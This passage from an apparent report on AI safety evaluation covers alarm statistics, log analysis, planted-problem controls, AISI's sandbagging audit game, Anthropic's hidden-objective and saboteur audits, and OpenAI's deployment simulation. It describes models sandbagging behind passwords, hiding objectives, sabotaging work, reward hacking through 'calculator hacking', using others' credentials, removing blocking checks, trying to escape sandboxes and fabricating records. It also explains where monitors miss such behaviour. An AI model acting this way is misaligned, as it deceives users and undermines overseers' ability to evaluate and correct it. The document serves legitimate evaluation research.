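Many of the alarms were correct but unimportant. The test detected that one set of photographs showed objects from the opposite side, although the classifier still recognised them. It also detected a difference between the standard training and test images of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the most unusual new examples to check whether the classifier gets them wrong.

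Safety testers could compare a new model's answers with its predecessor's in the same way. The comparison would probably flag almost every new model, since a change in the usual length of answers would be enough to trigger it.

Missing a real shift is the more serious problem. Testers can detect a shift only if it affects what they record. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, while its successor solves 40 honestly and cheats on another 20. If the testers record only passes and failures, the two sets of results are identical and no statistical test can separate them. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method, which compresses each image into a few numbers, so different images can look the same.

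### Alarms that wait for a decline

Testers may measure the right quantity and still misjudge how it will change. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three language models in conversations of 100 turns each. Every turn reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer. Şenol also tracked quality measures that might warn of mistakes when the right answer is unknown. The results for GPT-4o-mini were as follows.

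| Measure (0 to 1) | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability: similarity of reasoning across repeated attempts | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence: absence of contradictions between steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency: agreement of final answers across repeated attempts | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Accuracy collapsed while coherence barely changed and stability rose. In a separate analysis of shorter tasks, stability and coherence rose for this model as accuracy fell. A monitor that checked only for drops in coherence or stability would have missed the failure. Şenol's explanation is that a model with the wrong stock count can still reason from it clearly and repeatedly. When a correct summary replaced the earlier conversation, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy after turn 20 was 0.65 instead of 0.09, so the questions had not become too hard.

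An alarm for change in either direction would have gone off when stability rose, but the rise would not have shown that the answers were getting worse. Alarms based on coherence also gave false warnings. In conversations that used the correct summary, one rule detected a planned increase in difficulty in 11 of 18 cases for one model and 16 of 18 for another. It also went off in 6 of 12 and 3 of 12 conversations, respectively, where the difficulty never changed.

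Even a monitor that knows the right answers needs a lot of data. If accuracy starts at p₀ and falls to p₁, and the monitor averages W turns from each of m conversations, the smallest drop it can reliably detect is about

(1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √(mW)

for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. Starting from 80% accuracy and averaging 20 turns, that is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for 18. If the monitor checks after every turn, it must be stricter each time to avoid false alarms, and the figures rise to 38, 15 and 9 points.

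The three models were small or old by current standards and the tasks were narrow, so the size of the collapse does not indicate how leading models behave. The finding about alarms probably applies more widely, because a model of any size can be consistently wrong.

### Reading the logs

A log records what an AI agent received, wrote and did during a test, so testers can read it to find out how the agent got its score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs from well-known agent benchmarks and compared their findings with reports from METR, AISI, Apollo Research and others.

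| Problem | Examples from the logs |
|---|---|
| The score is too high | Agents found the answers to hacking challenges in blogs, or looked up a bug's later fix in the project's history |
| The score is too low | Errors in using tools accounted for more than half of failures in some tests; a scoring bug cost Claude Sonnet 4.5 16% |
| The ability does not carry over to real use | Project maintainers would reject about half the code that passed one programming benchmark |
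| A good score hides harmful actions | Customer-service agents refunded or charged more than twice the correct amount |

Kirgis and colleagues then closely examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and must follow company policy. They looked first for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and for tasks that better agents failed more often. AI judges read the logs, and people checked each task the judges flagged. Half of the tasks were faulty. Nine had an official answer that broke the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

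The benchmark's score is the share of tasks that an agent solves on all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the agents scored under 2% on the faulty half. Some of that gap exists because the search for faulty tasks began with tasks that agents failed, but the manual checks make it unlikely that most of the faulty tasks were merely hard.

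The logs also showed a weakness that was not visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

The AI judges that read long logs can also be wrong, so they would need evaluating too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task, and they recommend checking the judges against human readers. This is persuasive for behaviour that testers can describe in advance, but less so for a new kind of misbehaviour, which both the judges and the people checking them may miss. The log may also leave out the reasoning that matters, since AISI found that many models cheated without first writing anything about it.

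Kirgis and colleagues give no general false-alarm rate, and the rate would depend on the question. Testers looking for a rare and serious act, such as an agent deleting a database, can accept many false alarms because people can check each one. To estimate how often something happens, testers need to know both how many cases the judge misses and how many of its alarms are false. Counting the missed cases is harder because it requires logs in which testers already know where the problems are.

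## How can evaluators check that their tests would catch a problem?

To find out how many problems a pipeline misses, testers need cases that they already know contain a problem, called positive controls. They can make these by planting problems themselves. For example, a developer could train a copy of its model to give bad medical advice, run the usual tests on it, and check whether the problem appears in the report.

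A negative control is a case known to be free of the problem, such as the training runs in which Howe blocked an ability from forming. Testers use it to measure how often the pipeline flags a problem that isn't there. They need negative controls as well as planted problems, because a pipeline that flagged every model would find every planted problem and still be useless.

### What 20 out of 20 proves

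If testers plant 20 problems and the pipeline finds them all, its detection rate could still be below 100%. A pipeline with an 86% detection rate would find all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), and one with a lower rate would do so less often. So at 95% confidence, the detection rate is at least 86% for problems of that kind. In general, finding all n planted problems supports a rate of at least 0.05^(1/n) at the same confidence level.

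The last column below reuses the invented figures from the earlier Bayes' rule example, in which 10% of models are dangerous and the pipeline wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

| Planted problems found | Detection rate supported | Chance that a passing model is dangerous, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% | 6.9% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% | 2.5% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 1.6% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 0.6% |

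Negative controls follow the same arithmetic. If 20 harmless models raise no alarm, the false-alarm rate is at most 14%.

The calculation assumes that the 20 results are independent. Twenty models with the same fault, trained in the same way, provide little more evidence than one. Even an average correlation of 0.2 between results would mean that the 20 provide only about as much evidence as four independent results, and the detection rate they support would fall to just under 50%.

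### AISI's sandbagging game

On 9 December 2025, AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that the ability was there, each of them had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models were negative controls, two of which had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

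The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made them. It had 160 hours of staff time, access to the models' internals, and, for comparison, a small model it knew to be benign.

The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged Oak, but it also flagged all three benign models and reported that only Cedar was fit to deploy. One of the benign models, Yew, was a copy of the team's trusted comparison model, padded to look larger. The team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, partly because it expected better performance from a model of that apparent size.

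The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one of the benign models, but became less suspicious of Oak. Its final score was two out of five, below the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Outputs | Missed Cedar, whose mistakes resembled a weaker model's; many false alarms |
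| Prompts meant to bring out full ability | Prompts | Unreliable; some benign models improved as much as sandbaggers |
| Asking the model to write the user's messages | Prompts | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than benign models |
| Probes for deception | Internal activity | Correctly raised for Cedar; failed on Oak; some false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging* | Internal activity | About as useful as probes for deception |
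| Adding noise to internal activity* | Internal activity | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
| Splitting internal activity into readable features* | Internal activity | Found some suspicious features, but might not have changed the outcome |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Training | Restored both sandbaggers' performance; some benign models improved too |
| Training on a different test | Training | Worked on Cedar, which sandbagged widely, but not on Oak |
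| Training the model not to refuse | Training | No improvement in either sandbagger |

*Tried only after the teams knew the answers.

Training on a single correct answer was the most useful method. It raised the team's estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try it on the one test where Oak underperformed. When researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which would probably have exposed Oak. But the password raised that score by only 13 points, so the gain from training exaggerated how much Oak had been holding back. A benign model also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the team continued to suspect it.

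Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training mainly as a way to remove sandbagging. To find out what a model can do, a developer does not need to know whether it was underperforming deliberately. The researchers warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons.

An earlier practice game shows how much the result depends on the controls. Against simpler models, the blue team raised no false alarms and caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts. If AISI had stopped there, it would have rated transcript reading much more highly. Taylor and colleagues do not calculate detection rates, because the two games together involved only ten models and one blue team.

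### Anthropic's auditing games

In 2025, Anthropic ran a game in which four teams of human auditors looked for a model's hidden objective. The model aimed to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded its answers, and its developers had trained it to keep this secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

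Anthropic then gave the same challenge to AI agents, which testers can restart as often as they like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts. Lone agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The most important tools read the model's internals or searched its training data, and outside testers often cannot use such tools. Anthropic had used this challenge to develop the agent, so the result may not carry over to other models.

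Another agent held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person still had to review the transcripts. This result supports a detection rate of at least 39%.

AuditBench is a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used only prompts, raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many passages for the investigated model to continue. Tools that read the models' internals helped with some models, but less than the best prompting tools did.

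The investigator's success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of training to 22.2% for the hardest. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so these figures do not show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could detect a problem without helping the investigator identify it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool that read the model's internals highlighted features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A control that checked only the tool would have missed this failure.

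In January 2026, Anthropic checked a lighter version of its pre-release audit by running it on five versions of Claude (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Researchers trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to avoid detection. The other two were benign and served as negative controls. An AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations, and a researcher with two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly.

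The agent's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of transcripts. The control therefore revealed a silent failure and the step that caused it.

Both benign versions used as negative controls misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. If the released model had been the comparison, the agent would have caught all three saboteurs without help. A pipeline can therefore look better than it is if its negative controls misbehave less than the models it will have to evaluate.

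### Faults in the pipeline itself

A pipeline can also fail because of a fault in its own software or answer key. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports several such faults in the authors' own work, which checked five safety benchmarks by editing the questions and rescoring two small open models. Scores should stay roughly the same when only the wording or format changes, but should usually change if the edit alters the property that the benchmark measures.

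The faults below would have changed their findings. The controls in the last column are simple ones that could have exposed them.

| Fault | How the result looked | Control that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| One type of format edit never reached the scorer | The format made no difference | A destructive edit sent by the same route should lower the score |
| The software could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong | The model seemed untruthful | Correct answers in varied wording should all get full marks |
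| The answer key treated the stereotyped sentence as correct | A score of 99% suggested excellent fairness | A dummy model that always picks the stereotype should get the worst score |
| Correct options always came first | A model scored 100% | A dummy model that always picks the first option should do no better than chance |
| The scorer could not see the probability of either possible label | Rewording had no effect at all | Toxic and harmless text should get different labels |

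The researchers introduced the fault that hid the label probabilities while repairing the format edits. They noticed it only because they inspected the scorer's raw output after a rerun. Testers therefore need to repeat their controls after every repair. Li and colleagues recommend that testers add an automatic check for each fault they fix, so that the check fails if the fault returns.

Li and colleagues recorded the faults they ran into rather than planting faults deliberately, because planting requires knowing in advance which faults to plant. Their record shows that such faults occur in practice, but a single project cannot show how common they are. The two approaches complement each other, because once one team has found a fault by accident, other teams can easily plant it as a control in their own pipelines.

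Testers can check an answer key in a similar way, by reversing the labels of 20 correctly marked items and counting how many a method like Land and Bikel's flags. If it flags all 20, it probably detects at least 86% of reversed labels. Real labelling mistakes may be harder to find, because people are more likely to make them on confusing questions.

### Are planted problems like real ones?

Problems that researchers train into a model may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models given extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. The researchers compared each model's internal activity with the original model's as both processed the first few words of unrelated web pages. The difference often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent with this information was more than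 twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

A problem that arises during ordinary training may not leave the traces that a deliberately planted one does, and testers may have no earlier model without the problem to compare against. A high detection rate on planted problems could therefore overstate how well the tests would catch unplanted ones.

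Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting the same behaviours with seven training methods. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They adjusted the training so that each version showed the behaviour about equally often. One tool, which describes a model's internal activity in words, identified the behaviour 41% of the time on average, but only 11% of the time for the most realistic method, which worked the behaviour into a normal stage of training. These were small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, so the numbers may not apply to dangerous behaviour in a leading model. But they show that a result from one training method is a poor guide to results from another.

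Planting a problem in a model can make the problem harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked whether models with planted problems had kept their general abilities. In one set of 19 models, a simple method of reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76), so damage from training may have hidden the planted behaviour from this method. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted problem shows the intended behaviour, remains as capable as the original and still writes naturally.

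A real sandbagger could also be easier to catch than Cedar. Taylor and colleagues note that a model which works out for itself that it should underperform might say so in its written reasoning, whereas their red team trained the behaviour into Cedar directly. Nobody yet knows whether planted problems are generally easier or harder to find than real ones, so a detection rate measured on planted problems could be too high or too low for real ones.

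### What a missed control proves

Every planted problem is one that somebody has already imagined, but the problems of most concern here may come with a new ability. One good reason to run controls anyway is that a pipeline that misses known problems cannot be trusted with unknown ones, so a failure is informative. After the blue team recommended Cedar for deployment, a clean report from the same methods on a new model would be weak evidence that the model was safe. This argument is weaker when the planted problem is harder to find than any real one is likely to be. The red team was trying to win, whereas nobody works to hide an accidental fault.

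Finding all the planted problems proves much less, because real problems may be of unfamiliar kinds. Suppose a pipeline finds 20 of 20 planted problems and catches 86% of real problems of familiar kinds. If half of real problems are unfamiliar and it catches only 10% of those, it catches 48% overall. With the earlier figures, a model that passes then has a 5.7% chance of being dangerous, instead of 1.6%. Planting more problems of familiar kinds would not reveal this. Nobody knows what share of real problems is unfamiliar, but it is likely to be higher when a model has changed in kind.

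Controls also go out of date, since a grader that caught a problem in last year's model may miss it in this year's. Testers should therefore train the problem into a copy of the model they are about to test, which they need permission to do.

### Leaving out a class of problem

Testers can better approximate an unfamiliar problem by leaving out one class of problem while they design the pipeline, then using that class as the control. Suppose one team designs honesty tests using only models that state falsehoods. A second team then plants a model that misleads people by omitting true facts, as in Lun Wang's example. If the tests miss it, they probably depend on the kind of dishonesty their designers had in mind.

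AuditBench came close to doing this. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on only 6 of the 14 behaviours, although their headline results combine all 14. They also tuned the tools only on models with the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, tools that read internals raised the investigator's success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and made little difference when it had learned from examples. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with ordinary chat. The stronger training also made the models harder to audit, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the drop. Still, testing only on models with the weaker training would have made the tools look more useful than they were.

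For this kind of control, the number of left-out classes matters most. Finding 20 models from one left-out class shows mainly that the pipeline can handle that class. Finding problems from all five of five left-out classes supports a detection rate of at least 55% for similar new classes, and supporting a rate of at least 86% would take all 20 of 20. Testers could leave out each class in turn, but people cannot forget the classes they have already seen. AI agents suit this work better because testers can restart them with no memory of earlier rounds.

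The method measures how well a pipeline handles problems its designers did not prepare for. But somebody has to think of each class of problem before leaving it out, so the method cannot include problems that nobody has imagined.

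## How can evaluators find behaviour that no test was written for?

To find a problem nobody has thought of, testers have to watch what a model does without deciding in advance what to look for. They need situations they did not design and a way to notice unfamiliar misbehaviour among very many ordinary replies.

### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with an unreleased model. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* sets out five steps:

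1. Sample recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an AI auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grading instructions for each kind, and record how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

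In the last step, the researchers check whether each rate moved in the direction they forecast and how close the forecast was. They also check whether an important kind of misbehaviour missing from the list appeared in real use. This check matters most for silent failure, because accurate forecasts for the listed categories provide no information about unlisted ones.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before they might miss it. They sampled about 700,000 real conversations and assumed their audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, which suggests that no new kind occurred at a higher rate than 2.86 per 100,000 replies.

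The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the audit. If the auditor recognised only 30% of cases, it would find about six of the 20 on average and would have about an 8% chance of finding ten. A new capability could cause the auditor to miss more cases like this. Using the same auditor before and after release would not reveal the weakness, since it would miss the same cases both times.

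The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an older set of tests made from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the older tests did so in 7.

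Three of the older tests' six misses involved extremist content. GPT-5.1 produced it in 2.0 of every 100,000 replies, up from 0.1 for GPT-5, but the older tests recorded no unsafe answers on extremism from either model or from the two that followed. Rates this low are based on a handful of replies.

On average, the simulation scored no better than the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, though it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. The assumption was hard to beat because many rates hardly changed between the two models. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories. This second comparison is more useful to testers worried about a change in the model, because they cannot predict a change by assuming there will be none. But they do not know beforehand which categories will change.

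The team also made some of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release. It registered a first set on 6 March, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The first set beat the older tests in 7 of 9 comparable categories, but chance could explain its overall advantage.

### Calculator hacking

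GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this "calculator hacking" as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and the most frequent kind of misaligned behaviour in the study.

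OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. The nearest category on its current list, lying about tools, covers misreporting a tool's output or inventing a result. In calculator hacking, the model is deceptive about where its answer came from. The tool really runs and the sum may be right, so a grader that checks the answer against the tool's output finds nothing wrong.

The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, and found that their automated audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. This is encouraging, but finding one problem out of one shows only that the detection rate is at least 5%, at 95% confidence. The behaviour was also fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it.

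By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was on the list, but the forecast for it was the least accurate of all 20.

| | Calculator hacking per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in real use | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 in real use | 35.2 |

The problem had tripled, to 21 times the forecast, although the simulation indicated that it had nearly gone away. The new method failed silently, because nothing about the figure of 1.7 looked wrong. The comparison after release exposed the failure.

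To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Users' requests were then the same in the simulation and in real use, so any remaining gap had to come mainly from the simulation's software and tools. Most of the largest errors came from these, and without those errors, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main fault was running the model through different software from the live product. They have since corrected this.

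Developers could run a similar check before release by replaying the current model's past conversations through that same model. If the simulation does not reproduce the known rate of 11.0, they have reason to distrust its forecast for the next model. The check could still miss a fault that affects only the next model.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

A simulation can reveal only behaviour that occurs in its sample. The chance that a behaviour will occur there is calculated in the same way as the chance of encountering a rare trigger in a black-box test.

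| True rate | Chance of at least one case in 100,000 replies | In 1 million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% |

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Rarer behaviours could still cause serious harm in a popular product. If a model gives 100 million replies a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million replies will occur about ten times a day, yet a simulation of a million replies will probably miss it.

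Even if a rare case is in the sample, the auditor has to pick it out. Suppose an auditor catches 98% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. In a million replies with ten real cases, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. The share of false alarms would be much higher for rarer behaviour. Grouping similar alarms lets people review a few groups instead of thousands of replies, but a behaviour that appears only once does not form a group.

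Testers can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. If all the cases occur in 1% of conversations, sampling only from those makes each sampled conversation 100 times as likely to contain a case. But testers may not know which conversations are risky when the behaviour is unknown.

### Situations that old conversations lack

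People ask a model for things they think it can do. If a model can repair one function in a program, users will ask it to do that. Its successor may be able to rebuild a company's whole payment system in a week, but the old conversations contain no such request, and the successor may handle every old request well. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* warns against treating its results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

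Evaluators can find new behaviour by replaying old conversations with a new model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. When GPT-5.1 wrote new replies to them, calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate as in real use. People had been asking ChatGPT to do sums for years, so the old conversations already included the kind of request that brought out the new behaviour.

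WildChat was much less useful for forecasting misbehaviour tied to newer uses. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, forecasting errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, so they gave little opportunity for long tasks. OpenAI's recent private data gave better forecasts, but would have the same weakness if a new model changed how people used ChatGPT.

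Deployment simulation also covers only one reply per conversation. If a model steers a user gradually over 20 messages, testers see at most one step of it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but those results are weak evidence about a future model that is better at gradual persuasion.

For agents, testers have to reproduce the tools as well as the conversation. OpenAI could not safely let an unreleased model change live systems, so it had a second model simulate the tools' responses. It based the simulations on about 120,000 records of its employees' work with Codex. The second model could consult the original record, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A third model tried to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated record in 49.5%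 of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the second model lacked the extra information. But the original record is less helpful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is more likely if the new model has a new ability.

### AI auditors

Testers can also have an AI agent create the situations. In Anthropic's Petri, a researcher writes a short instruction, such as to explore whether a model will hide a mistake from its manager. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and reacts to what the tested model does. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try something else. Petri then analyses the transcripts and picks out the most interesting ones for people to read.

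Later versions of Petri have added scenarios and made the tests more realistic. *Petri 2.0* (2026), from Anthropic, added 70 scenarios. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can run tests with the model's real system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. AISI built a tool on Petri that simulates a programming agent working inside an AI company.

The researcher chooses where a conversation starts, though the auditor may take it in a direction the researcher did not expect. In one broad search for harmful behaviour by agents, Anthropic's researchers thought of scenarios in which a failure would plausibly do harm, wrote them up as simulated deployments, and ran them in Petri. This method can reveal unexpected actions in those scenarios, but it is less likely to reveal harms that arise only in situations the researchers did not imagine.

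On 3 December 2026, OpenAI described AI auditors that it gives large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that they found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, and trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. Some models had fabricated records without telling the user. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the results depend on the auditors' access and resources, and do not show how often the problems occur in real use.

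Auditors and deployment simulation work well together. An auditor can discover that a model will fabricate a record, and testers can then add this behaviour to their list and measure how often it occurs in replayed conversations.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. The AI investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues tested missed the planted behaviour 42% of the time even with its best tool.

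An auditor's average score may also hide a new problem. Sheahan and Carroll used an AI judge to rank models by how often they misbehaved in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and compared this with a published ranking based on Petri. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order matched in 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising, since Petri tests for serious misbehaviour such as deception and undermining oversight, while WildChat consists of everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether models with more everyday faults also misbehave seriously more often, or whether Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults. If the score mostly reflects everyday faults, a rare and serious new behaviour would hardly change it, and testers would have to find the behaviour in the transcripts.

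### Letting a model invent the tasks

In Petri, people usually supply the starting idea. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) has a model do this too. A "scientist" model invents tasks, sets them for a "subject" model, and assesses the answers, looking for surprising abilities and failures. As the subject, GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. People who reviewed tasks invented by GPT-4o judged a high proportion of them valid and largely agreed with the model's marking of its own answers.

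The method could find an ability that no benchmark covers, because nobody has to name the ability first. But the scientist has to think of the task and judge the answer, so an ability that is new to it may go untested. The abilities that worry safety testers most are also very different from those that short puzzles test. To discover that a model can run a week-long attack on a network, the scientist would need to build a suitable network as well as write a prompt.

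### Comparing two models

A developer can also look for whatever the new model does that the old one did not. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges group the problems they found in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The judges had no list of faults to look for, yet they found known differences between the models, including that GPT-5 was less colloquial and made fewer untrue statements.

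Deployment simulation makes the comparison fairer, because both models can answer the same prompts. Suppose each answers 100,000 prompts and the auditor finds ten replies of one odd kind, all from the new model. If the two models were equally likely to produce such replies, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. But if the auditor checks 1,000 kinds of reply, each with ten cases, then about one kind will come entirely from the new model by chance, even if the models don't differ. Auditors should therefore search for differences in one half of the prompts and confirm them in the other.

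Evaluators can also compare two models' internals, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* did for narrowly trained models. This is easiest when one model is a modified copy of the other. Two models trained separately may represent the same idea in different ways, so evaluators first have to work out which parts correspond.

Most differences between models are harmless, so people still have to judge which ones matter. Comparing models also misses any fault they share. If the old model already misled people by omission and no one noticed, a new model that does it equally often will look unchanged.

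### Can tests evolve with the models?

Lun Wang proposes tests that evolve along with the models they test. A system that kept generating tests could respond to each new model, whereas a fixed test starts to go out of date as soon as its designers finish it.

Parts of such a system already exist. OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against models that were themselves learning to resist it. When OpenAI built its tool simulation, AI agents spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and the model that tried to detect it. The tests became harder in both cases, but people had already decided what the system should look for, which was successful attacks for GPT-Red and signs of a fake for the detector. These results are good evidence that tests can keep pace with models in difficulty, but much weaker evidence that they can discover a new kind of harm.

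A system that writes new tests would need some way to tell useful ones from useless ones. If it earned credit for every failure it provoked, it might produce contrived situations or exploit the grader's mistakes. If it earned credit for surprising results, it might mostly collect oddities. Scores would also be hard to compare over time, since a new model could do better merely because its tests were easier. Testers could address this by also giving the new tests to the old model and keeping some tests fixed.

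A more serious objection is that testers built from similar models share their blind spots. A tester that checks only whether each statement is true will not devise a test for misleading omissions, and this gap will carry over into each later generation of tests.

Sheahan and Carroll's ranking has a version of this problem, because an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's models alongside competitors'. They acknowledge that the judge might be "marking its own homework". The order of the 15 models hardly changed when they used a judge based on o3 instead (correlation 0.97), but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges could share the same bias.

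Testers from another company can help find behaviour that a developer's own tests miss. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models, covering behaviour such as sycophancy, self-preservation and helping with misuse. This reduces dependence on one company's assumptions but does not remove the assumptions that both companies share, and their models probably learned from much of the same text.

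Blind spots may also shrink as models improve. Sheahan found that GPT-5 was better than o3, and o3 better than o1, at detecting misbehaviour and judging how serious it was. But the comparison used human experts' labels as the standard, so it could not measure progress on problems that the experts would also miss.

The objection therefore limits Wang's proposal but does not refute it. Evolving tests can make known questions harder as models improve, and they will sometimes reveal something new. Developers also need evidence that does not depend on an AI model's judgement, so that they can check for blind spots the testers share. Some of that evidence comes from what happens to people who use the product.

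### What real use reveals

Sheahan's method starts from users' reactions. AI judges search past conversations for signs that the user became more upset or frustrated, then consider whether ChatGPT caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

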